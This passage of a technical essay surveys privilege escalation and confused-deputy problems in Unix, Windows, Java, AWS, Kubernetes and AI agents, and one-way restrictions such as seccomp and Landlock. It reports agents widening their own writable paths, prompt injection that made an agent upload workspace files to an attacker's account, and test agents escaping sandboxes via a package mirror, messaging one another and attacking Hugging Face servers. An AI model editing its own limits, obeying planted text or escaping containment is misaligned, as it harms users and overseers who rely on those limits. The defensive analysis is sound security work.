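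Microsoft doesn't consider this a breach of a security boundary. Its published criteria for fixing Windows flaws define a boundary as a logical separation between code and data with different levels of trust, such as the separation between user accounts. The criteria list User Account Control among features that add protection without guaranteeing it, and Microsoft doesn't promise a security update when someone bypasses one of these. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, explained in 2007 that such elevations weren't a boundary. One of their purposes was to push developers to write software that runs without administrator rights, and they probably succeeded.

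The weakness comes from using one account for two levels of trust. In 2024 Microsoft announced a replacement, Administrator Protection, which runs elevated programs under a hidden second account with its own files and settings and asks the user for approval each time. Microsoft does treat this one as a security boundary. James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero found nine ways around it, which Microsoft fixed. Several of them came from old User Account Control behaviour. Microsoft began releasing the feature in October 2025 and switched it off that December because of a compatibility problem.

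### Java's Security Manager

An operating system gives rights to a whole process, but a Java program often combines code from several sources in one process. Java's Security Manager was meant to give each piece of code its own rights. It began as a sandbox for applets, small programs that a browser downloaded and ran. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the first version allowed every operation that local code requested but denied applets access to files and the network. Java 1.2 instead treated all code as untrusted until the user granted it specific permissions.

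The new version used stack inspection. When code is about to open a file, the manager examines the chain of calls that led to that point and requires every piece of code in the chain to have permission. An applet without permission therefore can't open a file by calling a trusted library, because the applet is still in the chain. This makes stack inspection a good general defence against confused deputies.

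A library sometimes has a legitimate reason to do something its caller is not allowed to do. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) gives the example of an application that is not allowed to read files but calls Java's date library, which has to read a time-zone file. The library reads the file in a privileged block, which makes the Security Manager ignore code earlier in the call chain when it checks permissions.

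| Code in the chain | May read the time-zone file? | Ordinary call | Call in a privileged block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | No | Checked, so the read fails | Not checked |
| Date library | Yes | Checked | Checked, so the read succeeds |

Any code may use a privileged block, but only to exercise permissions it already has. The caller can still influence what the library does inside the block, which is dangerous. Mullan and Buckley counted over 1,200 methods in Java's own libraries that had to raise their privileges this way, and over 1,000 that had to check permissions. Reviewers had to examine every change to these methods.

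More drastically, code with the right permission could replace the manager with one that allowed everything, or remove it altogether, and every later check would pass. An attacker needed only one flaw that gave an applet this permission. In *Further Defenses for the Security Manager*, a discussion on OpenJDK's mailing list, researchers called disabling the manager a popular technique in recent Java exploits. They distinguished "self-protecting" managers from "defenseless" ones, which allow code permissions it can use to remove the manager.

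Coker, Maass and colleagues studied how harmless programs use Java's security manager and derived two rules, one restricting changes to the manager and the other restricting privilege escalation. Enforcing these rules at run time stopped a representative share of Java 7 exploits without breaking the harmless programs, because attackers had depended on flexibility that ordinary developers hardly used.

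Java's Security Manager denied any permission the policy didn't grant, so a developer who wanted to limit only file reading had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed. Because of stack inspection, an application also needed every permission its libraries needed, unless the libraries used privileged blocks. According to *JEP 411*, the easiest solution was often to grant a library all permissions. The checks were also slow, so Java left the manager off by default for programs started from the command line.

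Java's Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness on a 2020 industry list, and browsers no longer ran applets. Java 17 deprecated the manager in 2021. Java 18 stopped programs from installing a manager while running unless the user had explicitly allowed it. Since Java 24, released in March 2025, nobody can switch the manager on, and Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* says a later release will remove the remaining interface. Mullan and Buckley expected to delete over 50,000 lines of code, including tests.

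They recommend containers, hypervisors and operating-system filters instead. Inside Java's *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager* (2021) argues that the manager's flexibility made it ineffective, since people either avoided it or used it incorrectly, and incorrect use "gives a false sense of security". These views come from people who had to maintain the manager, but the muted reaction to its deprecation supports them. But unlike the manager, a container applies the same limits to everything inside it, so it can't give one library fewer rights than another in the same process.

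### Cloud accounts and clusters

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, keeps permissions in documents called policies, which customers attach to users and roles. A role is an identity that a person or program can take on temporarily. Creating, editing or attaching a policy also requires permission, which an administrator grants through another policy.

Anyone who can edit their own policy can give themselves every permission in the account, and so can many people who can create roles. A developer who sets up a new program may need to create a role for it and write the role's policy. If nothing limits that policy, the developer can give the role more rights than they have and then use the role.

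In 2018 AWS introduced permissions boundaries to make this kind of delegation safer. A boundary is a policy that sets the most an identity may do and grants nothing itself. The identity's permissions are then those that appear in both places:

effective permissions = permissions granted ∩ permissions boundary

An administrator can let the developer create roles only with a particular boundary attached. The roles then can't exceed that boundary, whatever the developer writes in their policies. This works only if the developer can't edit the boundary or detach it from a role, so the administrator has to withhold those permissions too. Some resources, such as storage, have their own policies, which can grant access directly to a named user in the same account. The boundary blocks such a grant only if it explicitly forbids the access.

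Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, by default lets users create, change or assign a role only if they already have every permission in it, over at least the same part of the cluster. A chain of grants can therefore spread and combine existing permissions but can't introduce new ones. For example, if one account may read passwords and another may send data out of the cluster, the two can give a third account both permissions.

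The rule has explicit exceptions, each of which is a permission in its own right:

- "Escalate" lets its holder write roles with permissions the holder lacks.
- "Bind" lets its holder assign a role without having the role's permissions.
- "Impersonate" lets its holder act as another user.

The exceptions have legitimate uses, for instance in software that installs other programs and may need to set up roles broader than its own. But an administrator can grant the exceptions by accident, because allowing "all actions" on roles also allows "escalate" and "bind".

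The rule also covers only changes to roles and their assignment. A user who may start a program in one part of the cluster can normally choose which of that part's service accounts it runs under, and so gain the use of that account's rights. The Kubernetes documentation warns about this and several other ways to gain rights. As in the matrix analysis of the settings file, a correct rule for one operation guarantees little until the designer has listed the other operations that lead to the same right.

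### Agents that can write their own settings

Besides recording its limits, a coding agent's settings can often define hooks, which are commands that the product runs automatically at certain moments, such as when the user submits a request. They can also list tool servers, which are separate programs that give the agent more tools, and the command that starts each one. According to NVIDIA, hooks and these start-up commands often run outside the sandbox. Writing to a settings file may therefore start a new program outside the sandbox.

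In 2025 security researchers disclosed flaws of this kind in several coding agents, which could change their own settings without approval. Text planted in material an agent read could lead it to switch off approval prompts or register a new program, allowing an attacker's code to run on the developer's machine. Vendors generally responded by making the agents ask the user to approve such changes.

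NVIDIA's stricter advice is to block all of the agent's writes to configuration files, with no option for the user to approve them. NVIDIA says users who want different settings should edit the files by hand. The rule also covers files of written instructions for the agent and extensions such as skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. One reason is that these files are shared with a project, so a malicious hook in a repository can affect everyone who copies it.

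This rule is harder to apply to products that give the agent a tool for changing its settings. Hossain and Mahmud (2026) studied such a product, their own agent software Dispach, in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*. A user asked the agent to create a file in a folder where it had no permission to write. The agent added the user's home folder to its list of writable locations and then created the file.

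Hossain and Mahmud divided the settings into three classes. The agent may change settings that give it abilities, such as which tools are on. It may not change settings that limit where it acts and who can reach it, or settings that control the checks. The settings tool enforces this by rejecting changes to six protected settings, even when the owner asks for them, because it can't distinguish the owner's message from a stranger's. One of the six is the list of people who may message the agent, which a stranger's message could otherwise lead the agent to extend.

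They tested this check against written prohibitions. Half of the requests for protected changes named the setting. The others described only a goal that the agent could reach most directly by changing it, such as using the agent's interface from a laptop on the same wireless network. The results for the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, were as follows:

| Protection | Goal described: changes saved | Setting named: changes saved |
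|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt that names the forbidden settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt that describes the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both prompts | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Check in the settings tool | 0 of 36 (3 attempts) | 0 of 36 (23 attempts) |

Each prompt worked only on requests phrased in its own terms, so a developer who tested a prohibition with requests in the same words would have seen it work every time. Across 167 cases on the two main models, the model tried to make a protected change in 65, and the check let none be saved. The code guarantees that result, so the number of attempts is more informative. It shows that the models did trigger the check.

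These rates don't measure how often the agent misbehaves unprompted, because every request told it that it could change its settings, and half asked for the protected change by name. In many of the saved changes, the agent was just following the request. The incident that prompted the study didn't recur in 24 runs with the main model. Each type of request also had only six wordings, so the effective sample is much smaller than 36.

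The check covers only changes made through the settings tool. An agent with a shell can edit the settings file directly, and turning on a shell is one of the changes the agent may make. Hossain and Mahmud say that operators who rely on the check must not give the agent a shell. Coding agents can rarely do without one, so the settings file must also be out of the shell's reach.

### Permissions for an agent that changes

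Even if an agent can't change its limits, it may change in other ways after the user has authorised it, such as by installing a package, connecting a tool server, rewriting its instructions or saving a new skill. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user's approval then no longer describes the agent that is running. An agent approved to read a calendar might later gain a payment tool without anyone deploying new code.

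Surapani and colleagues discuss a proposal to bind an agent's credentials to its exact configuration. The system computes a hash of the agent's instructions, model, tools and memory. A hash is a short value that changes if any part of its input changes. If the hash no longer matches the one recorded with the credentials, the credentials stop working until someone authorises the agent again. The idea resembles measured boot, in which a computer records a hash of each piece of software it loads as it starts.

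*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) works out a version with certificates. Each certificate contains a hash of the agent's list of skills, covering every skill's identity, version, code and permissions. Access continues only while the hash of the current list is the same:

H(current skills) = H(skills in the certificate)

The design leaves memory and preferences out of the hash, presumably because they change constantly and each change would cut off access. As a result, hostile text saved in memory can alter the agent's behaviour without cutting off its access. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier can change what a tool does without changing the hash.

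A matching configuration also doesn't show that the old permissions still suit the task. The clearest example in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) is a coding agent that finishes testing and moves on to deployment. Its model, tools and instructions are identical, but its next action has much more serious consequences. Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant list the kinds of change after which it stays valid, including changes of task phase, and be suspended after any other kind. Each grant also has a ceiling that only the user can raise. The agent's active permissions are those that the software proposes and the ceiling allows, much as with an AWS boundary. The agent may gain more permissions within the ceiling through good test results.

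Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that agents which extend themselves accumulate permissions and rarely give them up, a pattern they call a ratchet. An agent keeps tools that help it finish tasks, and later versions inherit them along with any excessive permissions from the original set-up. Tools that check inputs or permissions slow the work down, so a process that selects for success tends to discard them. Harmless tools can also become dangerous in combination, as when an agent that can read files gains a tool for sending mail.

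The argument is plausible, but Lin and colleagues' evidence concerns related questions. They cite tests on older models, in which agents failed to reject malicious outside tools about 93% of the time. In their own case study, all 40 attacks on one self-extending agent persisted, and its security scanner blocked only one. These figures show that agents accept harmful additions and keep them, but they don't measure whether an agent's permissions grow over time. An operator could also, in principle, remove unused tools.

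Whether new tools bring new permissions depends on the surrounding software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that writes itself a skill for sending bulk email, a capability its designers never intended. The skill is dangerous only if the agent's account is already allowed to send mail to anyone. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for agent software, activating a skill doesn't grant the file, shell or other permissions its tools need.

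### Patterns across the five cases

Each of these systems had rights that looked limited and turned out to include much larger ones:

| System | Right as granted | What it can amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Unix | Run a text editor as root | Run any program as root |
| Windows | Change one's own user settings | Direct a program that gets full rights without a prompt |
| Java | Replace the Security Manager | Every permission in the process |
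| AWS | Write the policy for a new role | Every permission in the account |
| Kubernetes | Start a program | The rights of other service accounts nearby |
| Coding agent | Switch on a tool | Rewrite the agent's own limits |

Some of these rights include the power to grant rights, as with an AWS policy or Java's security manager. These are comparatively easy to find because the operation's purpose is to change permissions. The Windows and Unix examples are harder to find, because a user setting or a text editor affects permissions only when a more privileged program reads the setting or somebody runs the editor as root.

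Windows, sudo and coding agents have also let a privileged program take instructions from a location that a less privileged party could write to. Forbidding particular edits helps only until someone finds another file that the program reads. Microsoft's second account and NVIDIA's rule about configuration files both put the whole category of data out of the less privileged party's reach. This is less convenient, but it doesn't depend on a complete list of dangerous settings.

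Inconvenience has also weakened many permission limits. Java developers granted all permissions because working out the right ones took too long, Microsoft removed prompts in Windows 7 because users disliked them, and Kubernetes administrators write "all actions" because it is shorter. Developers who run coding agents in a mode that bypasses approval do so for the same reason. People tend to abandon a precise policy when it is too inconvenient, so it matters how often a limit interrupts ordinary work.

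A boundary in AWS and the Kubernetes rule about grants handle this better than most, because people can change permissions within a maximum that they can't raise. An agent could work the same way, choosing its tools freely within limits that only its owner can edit. The difficult part is deciding which settings only the owner should control. Hossain and Mahmud protected six in September 2026. By October, while preparing Dispach for public release, they had extended the protection to nine categories. The additions included the model provider's address and the list of skills that may run code.

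## Allowed services that act with their own permissions

An agent that cannot change its own settings may still be able to call a service with broader permissions. If the agent can get the service to use those permissions for something the policy was meant to prevent, the service is a confused deputy, as a setuid program on Unix can be. Every check on the agent still passes because the service performs the action.

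### The compiler and the billing file

The name comes from a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes it, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could give the compiler the name of a file for optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for Tymshare on which features of the programming language people used, and wrote them to a file in its own folder. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that folder.

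The company's billing records were in the same folder. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

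The compiler had authority from two sources. It ran with the rights of the customer who started it, and Tymshare had also given it rights to the folder. When the compiler tried to open a file, it could not specify which authority it was using, so the operating system accepted either.

| File | Who chose it | Authority that should have applied | Authority that let the write through |
|---|---|---|---|
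| Statistics | Tymshare | Tymshare's | Tymshare's |
| Customer's own debugging file | Customer | Customer's | Customer's |
| Billing records | Customer | Customer's, which did not cover this file | Tymshare's |

The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse to put debugging output anywhere in its own folder, but Hardy pointed out that somebody with legitimate access might want it there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the folder held other sensitive files. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission, and to notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

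Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. With the customer's authority selected, the attempt to open the billing file would have failed. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some of those authorities had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

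### Passing the right together with the name

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file but no general permission for the folder. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the file where it should go. The compiler would write the statistics using Tymshare's capability and the debugging output using the customer's.

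A customer who has no right to write to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it. Typing the file's name doesn't help, because the compiler has no ambient authority that would let it open a file by name. In the original design, the customer supplied the name, Tymshare supplied the right to write, and the operating system combined them. A capability includes both the reference to the file and the right to use it, so both come from the same party.

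Open files in Unix are similar, since one program can pass them to another. The Ostia sandbox's monitor did this when it opened a file and handed it to the confined process. But a Unix program that receives an open file can normally still open other files by name, so the old confusion remains possible. Hardy thought that systems which added capabilities to conventional permissions sometimes got the disadvantages of both, and that capabilities had to be the foundation. He worked for the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system built that way.

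### Attacks that capabilities leave open

Capabilities prevent only some confused-deputy attacks, although later writers claimed that they prevent them in general. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this limit in their 2016 paper *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, where they also gave what they believed was the first formal definition of such an attack.

Their model is a small programming language in which pieces of code run with different levels of authority and share memory. Every memory location has an owner, and code may write to a location only if its authority is at least as high as the owner's. The access-control system checks this when the code writes. The capability system checks earlier and stops code from obtaining a reference that would let it write to a location it isn't allowed to. Both systems prevent an attacker from writing directly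 to a protected location, so they differ only in what happens when a more privileged program does the writing.

Let E[c] be a program in which the attacker's code c runs alongside trusted code, and let H(r) be the value in location r when the program finishes. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every c and every location r that the attacker wants to change, at least one of these statements is true:

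1. The attacker has no control over r. Whatever code c′ replaces c, E[c′] also finishes with H(r) in that location.
2. The attacker does not need a deputy. Some code running alone with the attacker's authority could have put H(r) there.

Under access control, the compiler fails on both counts. The contents of the billing file depend on which program the customer submits, and the customer could not have written them directly. Under capabilities, the customer can't produce a reference to the billing file, so this attack fails. Rajani and colleagues found three others that still succeed:

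| What the attacker influences | Example |
|---|---|
| The value that the deputy writes | A web server copies a visitor's text into a protected database |
| The deputy's choice between values | The deputy writes 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a flag that the attacker can set |
| The value written through a leftover reference | A reference to a protected location was already in shared memory, and the deputy writes the attacker's data through it |

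In each of these cases, the deputy already has a reference to the protected location, and the attacker affects only what the deputy does with it. Tymshare's customer, by contrast, chose the location. Capabilities stop an attacker from pointing a deputy at a new target, but they don't control how the deputy uses the rights it legitimately has.

Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack if the privileged code and the initial memory contain no references to anything the attacker wants to change. They acknowledged that this condition rules out almost all useful programs. Hardy's compiler would not meet the condition if a customer wanted to distort the statistics, because the compiler needs its reference to the statistics file and customers affect the file's contents by choosing which language features to use.

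Some influence of this sort is legitimate. For example, a customer's bill should depend on the program the customer submits. The definition therefore lets a designer exempt code that handles outside influence on purpose, but the proof then offers no protection if that code handles it incorrectly. Another approach records which sources have influenced each value and blocks writes on that basis. It can stop all the attacks in the table but slows the program.

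### Agents as deputies

An agent is also a deputy, because it acts with permissions from its user or operator and responds to text from other people. Surapani and colleagues observe that a deputy in an operating system receives a hostile request as an explicit call, whereas an agent may receive it as a sentence in an email.

In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a helper that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the user authorised only reading. The helper calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays. The service can confirm which program called it, but not that a stranger's email led to the call. Requiring a capability for making payments would not have helped, because the helper was supposed to have one. To prevent the payment, the agent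 would have had to give the helper a narrower right for this task.

Alternatively, a check in front of the payment service could examine the details of each call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) looked for such a check in the public code of the agent-building frameworks LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and in a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. They all let the developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a call with particular values is authorised. An agent with a refund tool can therefore send a refund to any account the tool accepts, unless the developer adds a check or the payment service has its own.

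Mellafe Zuvic's tool, ScopeGate, checks each call against approved accounts and a maximum amount, which the operator stores where the model cannot change them. It blocked all 48 calls in a prepared set of attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could see why its earlier attempts had failed. The prepared set had also exposed an error in an early version, which accepted an amount that was not a number. Both tests were small, and the tool's author ran them. The approach suits a merchant with one payout account better than an assistant that pays new suppliers every week.

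The person who gains from the agent's rights may also be its own user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition in terms of a set R of permitted pairs:

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

For example, an employee without access to the personnel database might ask an agent for everyone's salary. If the agent has administrative access to the database and answers the request, the employee has in effect gained that access. The agent should have used the employee's permissions for this query.

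CoSAI (2026), an industry group for AI security, describes an assistant that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. The gym's booking system could cancel any reservation and did not check whose it was. A sandbox would not have prevented this, because the assistant needed the booking system to do its job. CoSAI recommends that an agent's credentials specify which functions it may call, whose resources it may act on, and up to what limit.

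### An allowlist entry as a grant

A network allowlist is usually coarser than the gym's permissions because it specifies only a service's address. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine that can connect only to addresses on an allowlist. The list has to include the address of Anthropic's API, which programs use to access its models, but that address also accepts file uploads to any customer's account.

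Anthropic reports that outsiders found a way to get data out through this address. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a credential for the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy that enforced the allowlist checked only the destination, which was on the list, so it allowed the upload. The virtual machine worked correctly throughout.

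The mistake resembles Tymshare's, except that here the attacker supplied the credential rather than the name. The allowlist determined where a request could go, but the account it used depended on a credential from an unrelated source. To repair this, Anthropic added a new proxy that passes a request to the API only if it carries the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy therefore rejects an attacker's credential, and it also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

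The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Code that took full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to alter the proxy. Anthropic notes that the widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable, and that the allowlist proxy it had written itself was what failed.

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a grant of every function that a request to that address can reach. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Under the newer view, some lists grant a great deal. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under strict security policies, used a fixed list of 205 domains adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. The list includes model providers and container image registries, so a full review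 would need to cover what each of those services can do for a caller.

An operator can narrow the access it grants by checking more of each request. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that inspects encrypted connections and applies rules to the address, path and type of each request, so it can allow model downloads from a site but block the site's datasets. Environments can use a more permissive policy during set-up and switch to the agent's policy before the agent runs its first command. The switch takes effect only after the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old policy, so the agent can't inherit one.

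The rule for model providers can be narrower still. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a relay that adds the provider's credential itself and forwards only requests for the model's output. The agent never has the credential, and it can't use the provider's file storage or any tools that run on the provider's servers.

A monitor that checks credentials and functions can still allow a leak when outsiders can see what arrives at an approved destination. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which studies agents that pass tasks to one another, includes a proof that no monitor of this kind can prevent such a leak unless it also checks the content or amount of data. Anthropic's repair works because uploads now go to the user's own account, which the attacker can't read. If the approved service were a public code-hosting site, the agent could publish a secret there with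 the user's own credential.

### The package mirror in the OpenAI incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a permitted service much like the coding agent's package server. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package mirror, a server that keeps copies of public software libraries. The mirror had its own internet access for the limited purpose of downloading packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's technical report says this arrangement was meant to reduce direct contact with the outside world and make installation more reliable.

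The mirror had flaws that let agents make it send internet requests on their behalf, which turned it into a confused deputy. The agents also shared a credential, and from May onwards some of them left notes for one another on the mirror, which required no flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the minimal permission to install packages was also enough for the later message board, because the mirror's software does not isolate its users from one another. Houlamy and colleagues point out that a policy that restricts only destinations would have prevented neither problem.

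On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised mirror offline. Over two days the company removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions it had identified and restricted the requests agents could make. The tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the mirror. The repairs had closed particular routes, but the mirror still had its own connection to the internet.

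METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The agents were trying to pass their tests, many of which may have been impossible, and no outside attacker directed them.

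METR independently reviewed the agents' behaviour, but not the whole incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so the account of the mirror's flaws and their repair comes mainly from OpenAI. The models were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

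OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough when a sandbox can reach shared services that provide an indirect path. For high-risk work, it now prohibits both direct and indirect access, except to a controlled cache of web content when a task needs it. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes can still reach, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

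### Counting an agent's real reach

An operator can look for such paths before an agent starts work:

1. List every service the agent may call, including services on the same computer.
2. For each service, list the functions that the agent's credentials and network rules leave open.
3. For each function, record what it can reach and whose authority it uses. This may be the agent's, the service's own, or that of any credential the caller supplies.
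4. Record who else can read or change what the agent leaves there.
5. Do the same for every service that the listed services can call, until no new ones appear.

Write D(x) for everything that x can access directly and S(x) for the services it may call. The most that x could reach is then

R(x) = D(x) ∪ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the services in S(x). This is a worst case, in which the agent can make every service use any of its rights. If one of those is a right to change permissions, the count also has to include whatever the change could add. An agent's reach is smaller when the services work as intended, but then the policy depends on their code, so they are part of the trusted computing base.

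The coding agent's allowlist has a single entry, the package server. Suppose the developer's company runs this server for all its staff and agents, the agents share one account, and the server downloads any library it doesn't already have. The count might look like this:

| Function | Authority it uses | Reach if the server works as intended | Reach if the agent can misuse the server's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
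| Supply a stored library | The agents' shared account | Stored libraries | Every file the server can read |
| Download a missing library | The server's network access | Public package registries | Any address the server can connect to, including internal machines |
| Store files and records of requests | The agents' shared account | Notes that other agents can read | Libraries that staff and other agents install |
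| Manage accounts and settings | An administrator's account | None | Any right that an administrator can create |

Stricter rules on what the agent can send to the server would help. For example, a proxy could allow downloads and refuse uploads. But the proxy doesn't control what the server does after accepting a request. To limit the worst case, the company has to reduce the server's own permissions. An administrator could copy approved libraries onto a server that cannot open connections to other machines. Then a flaw in the download function wouldn't give the agent a route to the internet.

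Separate read-only accounts would remove the agents' shared storage but might not stop them from communicating, since METR found that permission to install packages was enough for that. Giving each agent its own server would prevent this communication and also stop agents from tampering with libraries that other people install. This would be less convenient for the developer, because a library missing from the approved set would hold up the work until an administrator added it. An agent that took over its server completely would gain only the approved libraries and control of a machine that cannot connect to anything else.

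## Restrictions that can be tightened but not loosened

An agent that takes over a package server with no outgoing connections still cannot reach the internet, because nothing it can do on that server adds a connection. Permissions can work the same way. If no operation available to an agent expands its permissions, the designer doesn't have to predict which operations the agent will try or how persuasive an attacker's text will be.

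### Why combined rights cannot grow

The coding agent, its helpers and all the programs they start can be treated as one group of untrusted parties. If members can only use their rights, give some up, or pass some on to other members, including new ones they create, then the group never gains a right that none of its members held at the start.

The proof is a short induction. The claim is true at the start, when the group's rights are A₀. Suppose it is still true after n operations, and in the next operation a member passes on a set of rights T. The member already held T, so T is part of Aₙ, and

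Aₙ₊₁ ⊆ Aₙ ∪ T = Aₙ ⊆ A₀

The claim is therefore true after n + 1 operations, and by repetition after any number. (The argument ignores rights over files that the group itself creates, since such a file holds only what the group could put there.)

Members can still combine their rights, as accounts in a Kubernetes cluster can, so a designer should choose the starting rights as if one party held them all.

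Harrison and colleagues' undecidability result is not a problem for a system like this, because anyone can read the group's rows in the starting matrix to find out which rights it might obtain. In the settings-file example, the command APPLY broke the condition because it gave the agent the right to run programs on the host, a right that no member of the group had held. The Kubernetes rule for granting roles meets the condition, but its three exceptions do not.

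### When an assumption fails

The induction assumes that no outside party grants the group more rights, that the enforcing code has no flaws, and that the rules cover every object that matters.

The first assumption fails if an approver clicks yes, or if a program on the host reads a file the agent has written and acts on it. The agent's limit is then A₀ plus whatever the approver or program might be led to add. The agent must also be unable to edit the check or its settings. In *ConfGuard*, which describes a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) wrote that such a monitor must be "outside the attacker's reach or it protects nothing". They propose keeping the checks and their configuration in a separate control system, outside the agent's container.

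A flaw in the enforcing code adds an operation that nobody designed. The induction covers only system calls that work as intended, so it does not rule out a faulty call that lets the agent take over the kernel. Using a formally verified kernel such as seL4 instead of Linux removes much of this risk.

The third assumption fails when a designer overlooks something. OpenAI's test agents had no permission to message one another, but their permission to install packages let them do so. Creating a file can also matter if a program outside the group looks for a file with that name, such as a missing settings file.

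Even if all three assumptions hold, the starting rights may be too broad, and the induction does not rule out harmful use of a right that the group was meant to have. Arunkumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports that a healthy machine has three operating cycles left. The agent is allowed to call the tool, and the data came from an approved source, but acting on the report would be an expensive mistake.

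### One-way restrictions in Linux

An ordinary Unix process gains rights mainly by starting a setuid program. Since 2012, Linux has let a process prevent this by setting its no_new_privs flag. Any setuid program it starts afterwards runs with the caller's rights, so sudo no longer works. Every program the process starts inherits the flag, and no system call clears it.

The flag applies only to starting a program and does not remove any rights the process already has. The process can still accept an open file from another process. It can also request that an existing service start a command, as run0 does, and the flag does not affect a process that the service starts. These other processes and services therefore have to make their own checks.

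Seccomp filters block system calls. A process without administrator rights must set the no_new_privs flag before it can install one. Otherwise it could run a setuid program under a filter that interferes with the calls the program uses to give up root's rights. A process can add more filters but can't remove any. The kernel runs all of them on each call and applies the strictest result, so adding a permissive filter later doesn't loosen the restrictions.

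Landlock works in a similar way for files and, in newer versions, for some network connections. Each time a process restricts itself, the kernel adds a layer, and an access succeeds only if every layer allows it:

allowed accesses = L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₖ

Adding a Landlock layer can shrink the set of actions a process is allowed to take but can't enlarge it. However, the process can still use a file it opened before the layer took effect, with the access it had then. Landlock also left some operations unrestricted for years, such as changing a file's owner. A designer who relies on added layers never expanding a process's rights has to count access to those open files among the starting rights and restrict the uncovered operations by other means.

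Agent products already use these features. On Linux, Codex CLI sets no_new_privs, blocks network access with seccomp, and gives commands a private view of the file system.

### OpenBSD pledge and BSD securelevels

OpenBSD added a system call named pledge in 2016. A program uses it to list the groups of system calls it still needs, such as those for reading files or using the network, and the kernel normally kills the program if it uses any other. Later calls to pledge can shorten the list but not extend it. Developers usually place the call after a program's start-up work, when the program needs fewer rights.

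Unlike the Linux restrictions, a pledge does not carry over when one program starts another, and the new program begins with no pledge unless the first also set a second list for its successors. OpenBSD's developers designed pledge mainly for authors who want to limit the damage from bugs in their own programs, and expect the new program to make its own pledge. That expectation doesn't suit an agent's shell, which may start any program. A developer who wanted to confine the shell with pledge would have to set the second list before starting it, or withhold permission to start programs.

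BSD securelevels, which date from 4.4BSD (1993), apply to a whole machine and restrict even root. The kernel keeps a number that root can raise but no ordinary process can lower while the system is running. At level 1, root can't write directly to disks in use or remove the flags that make certain files immutable, and on most versions it can't load new code into the kernel.

A reboot returns the machine to the lower level, and its start-up scripts run before the level rises again. An attacker who has root and can edit one of those scripts can therefore change the system at the next reboot. To prevent this, an administrator has to make the scripts immutable, along with every program and settings file they use, and it is easy to miss one. Legitimate maintenance also becomes harder, because changing a protected file means taking the machine out of service.

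| Restriction | What stays fixed | What resets or avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| no_new_privs | The process gains no rights by starting a program | A new process that an unrestricted program starts |
| seccomp | Installed filters on system calls | A new process started from outside; a privileged debugger can also suspend the filters |
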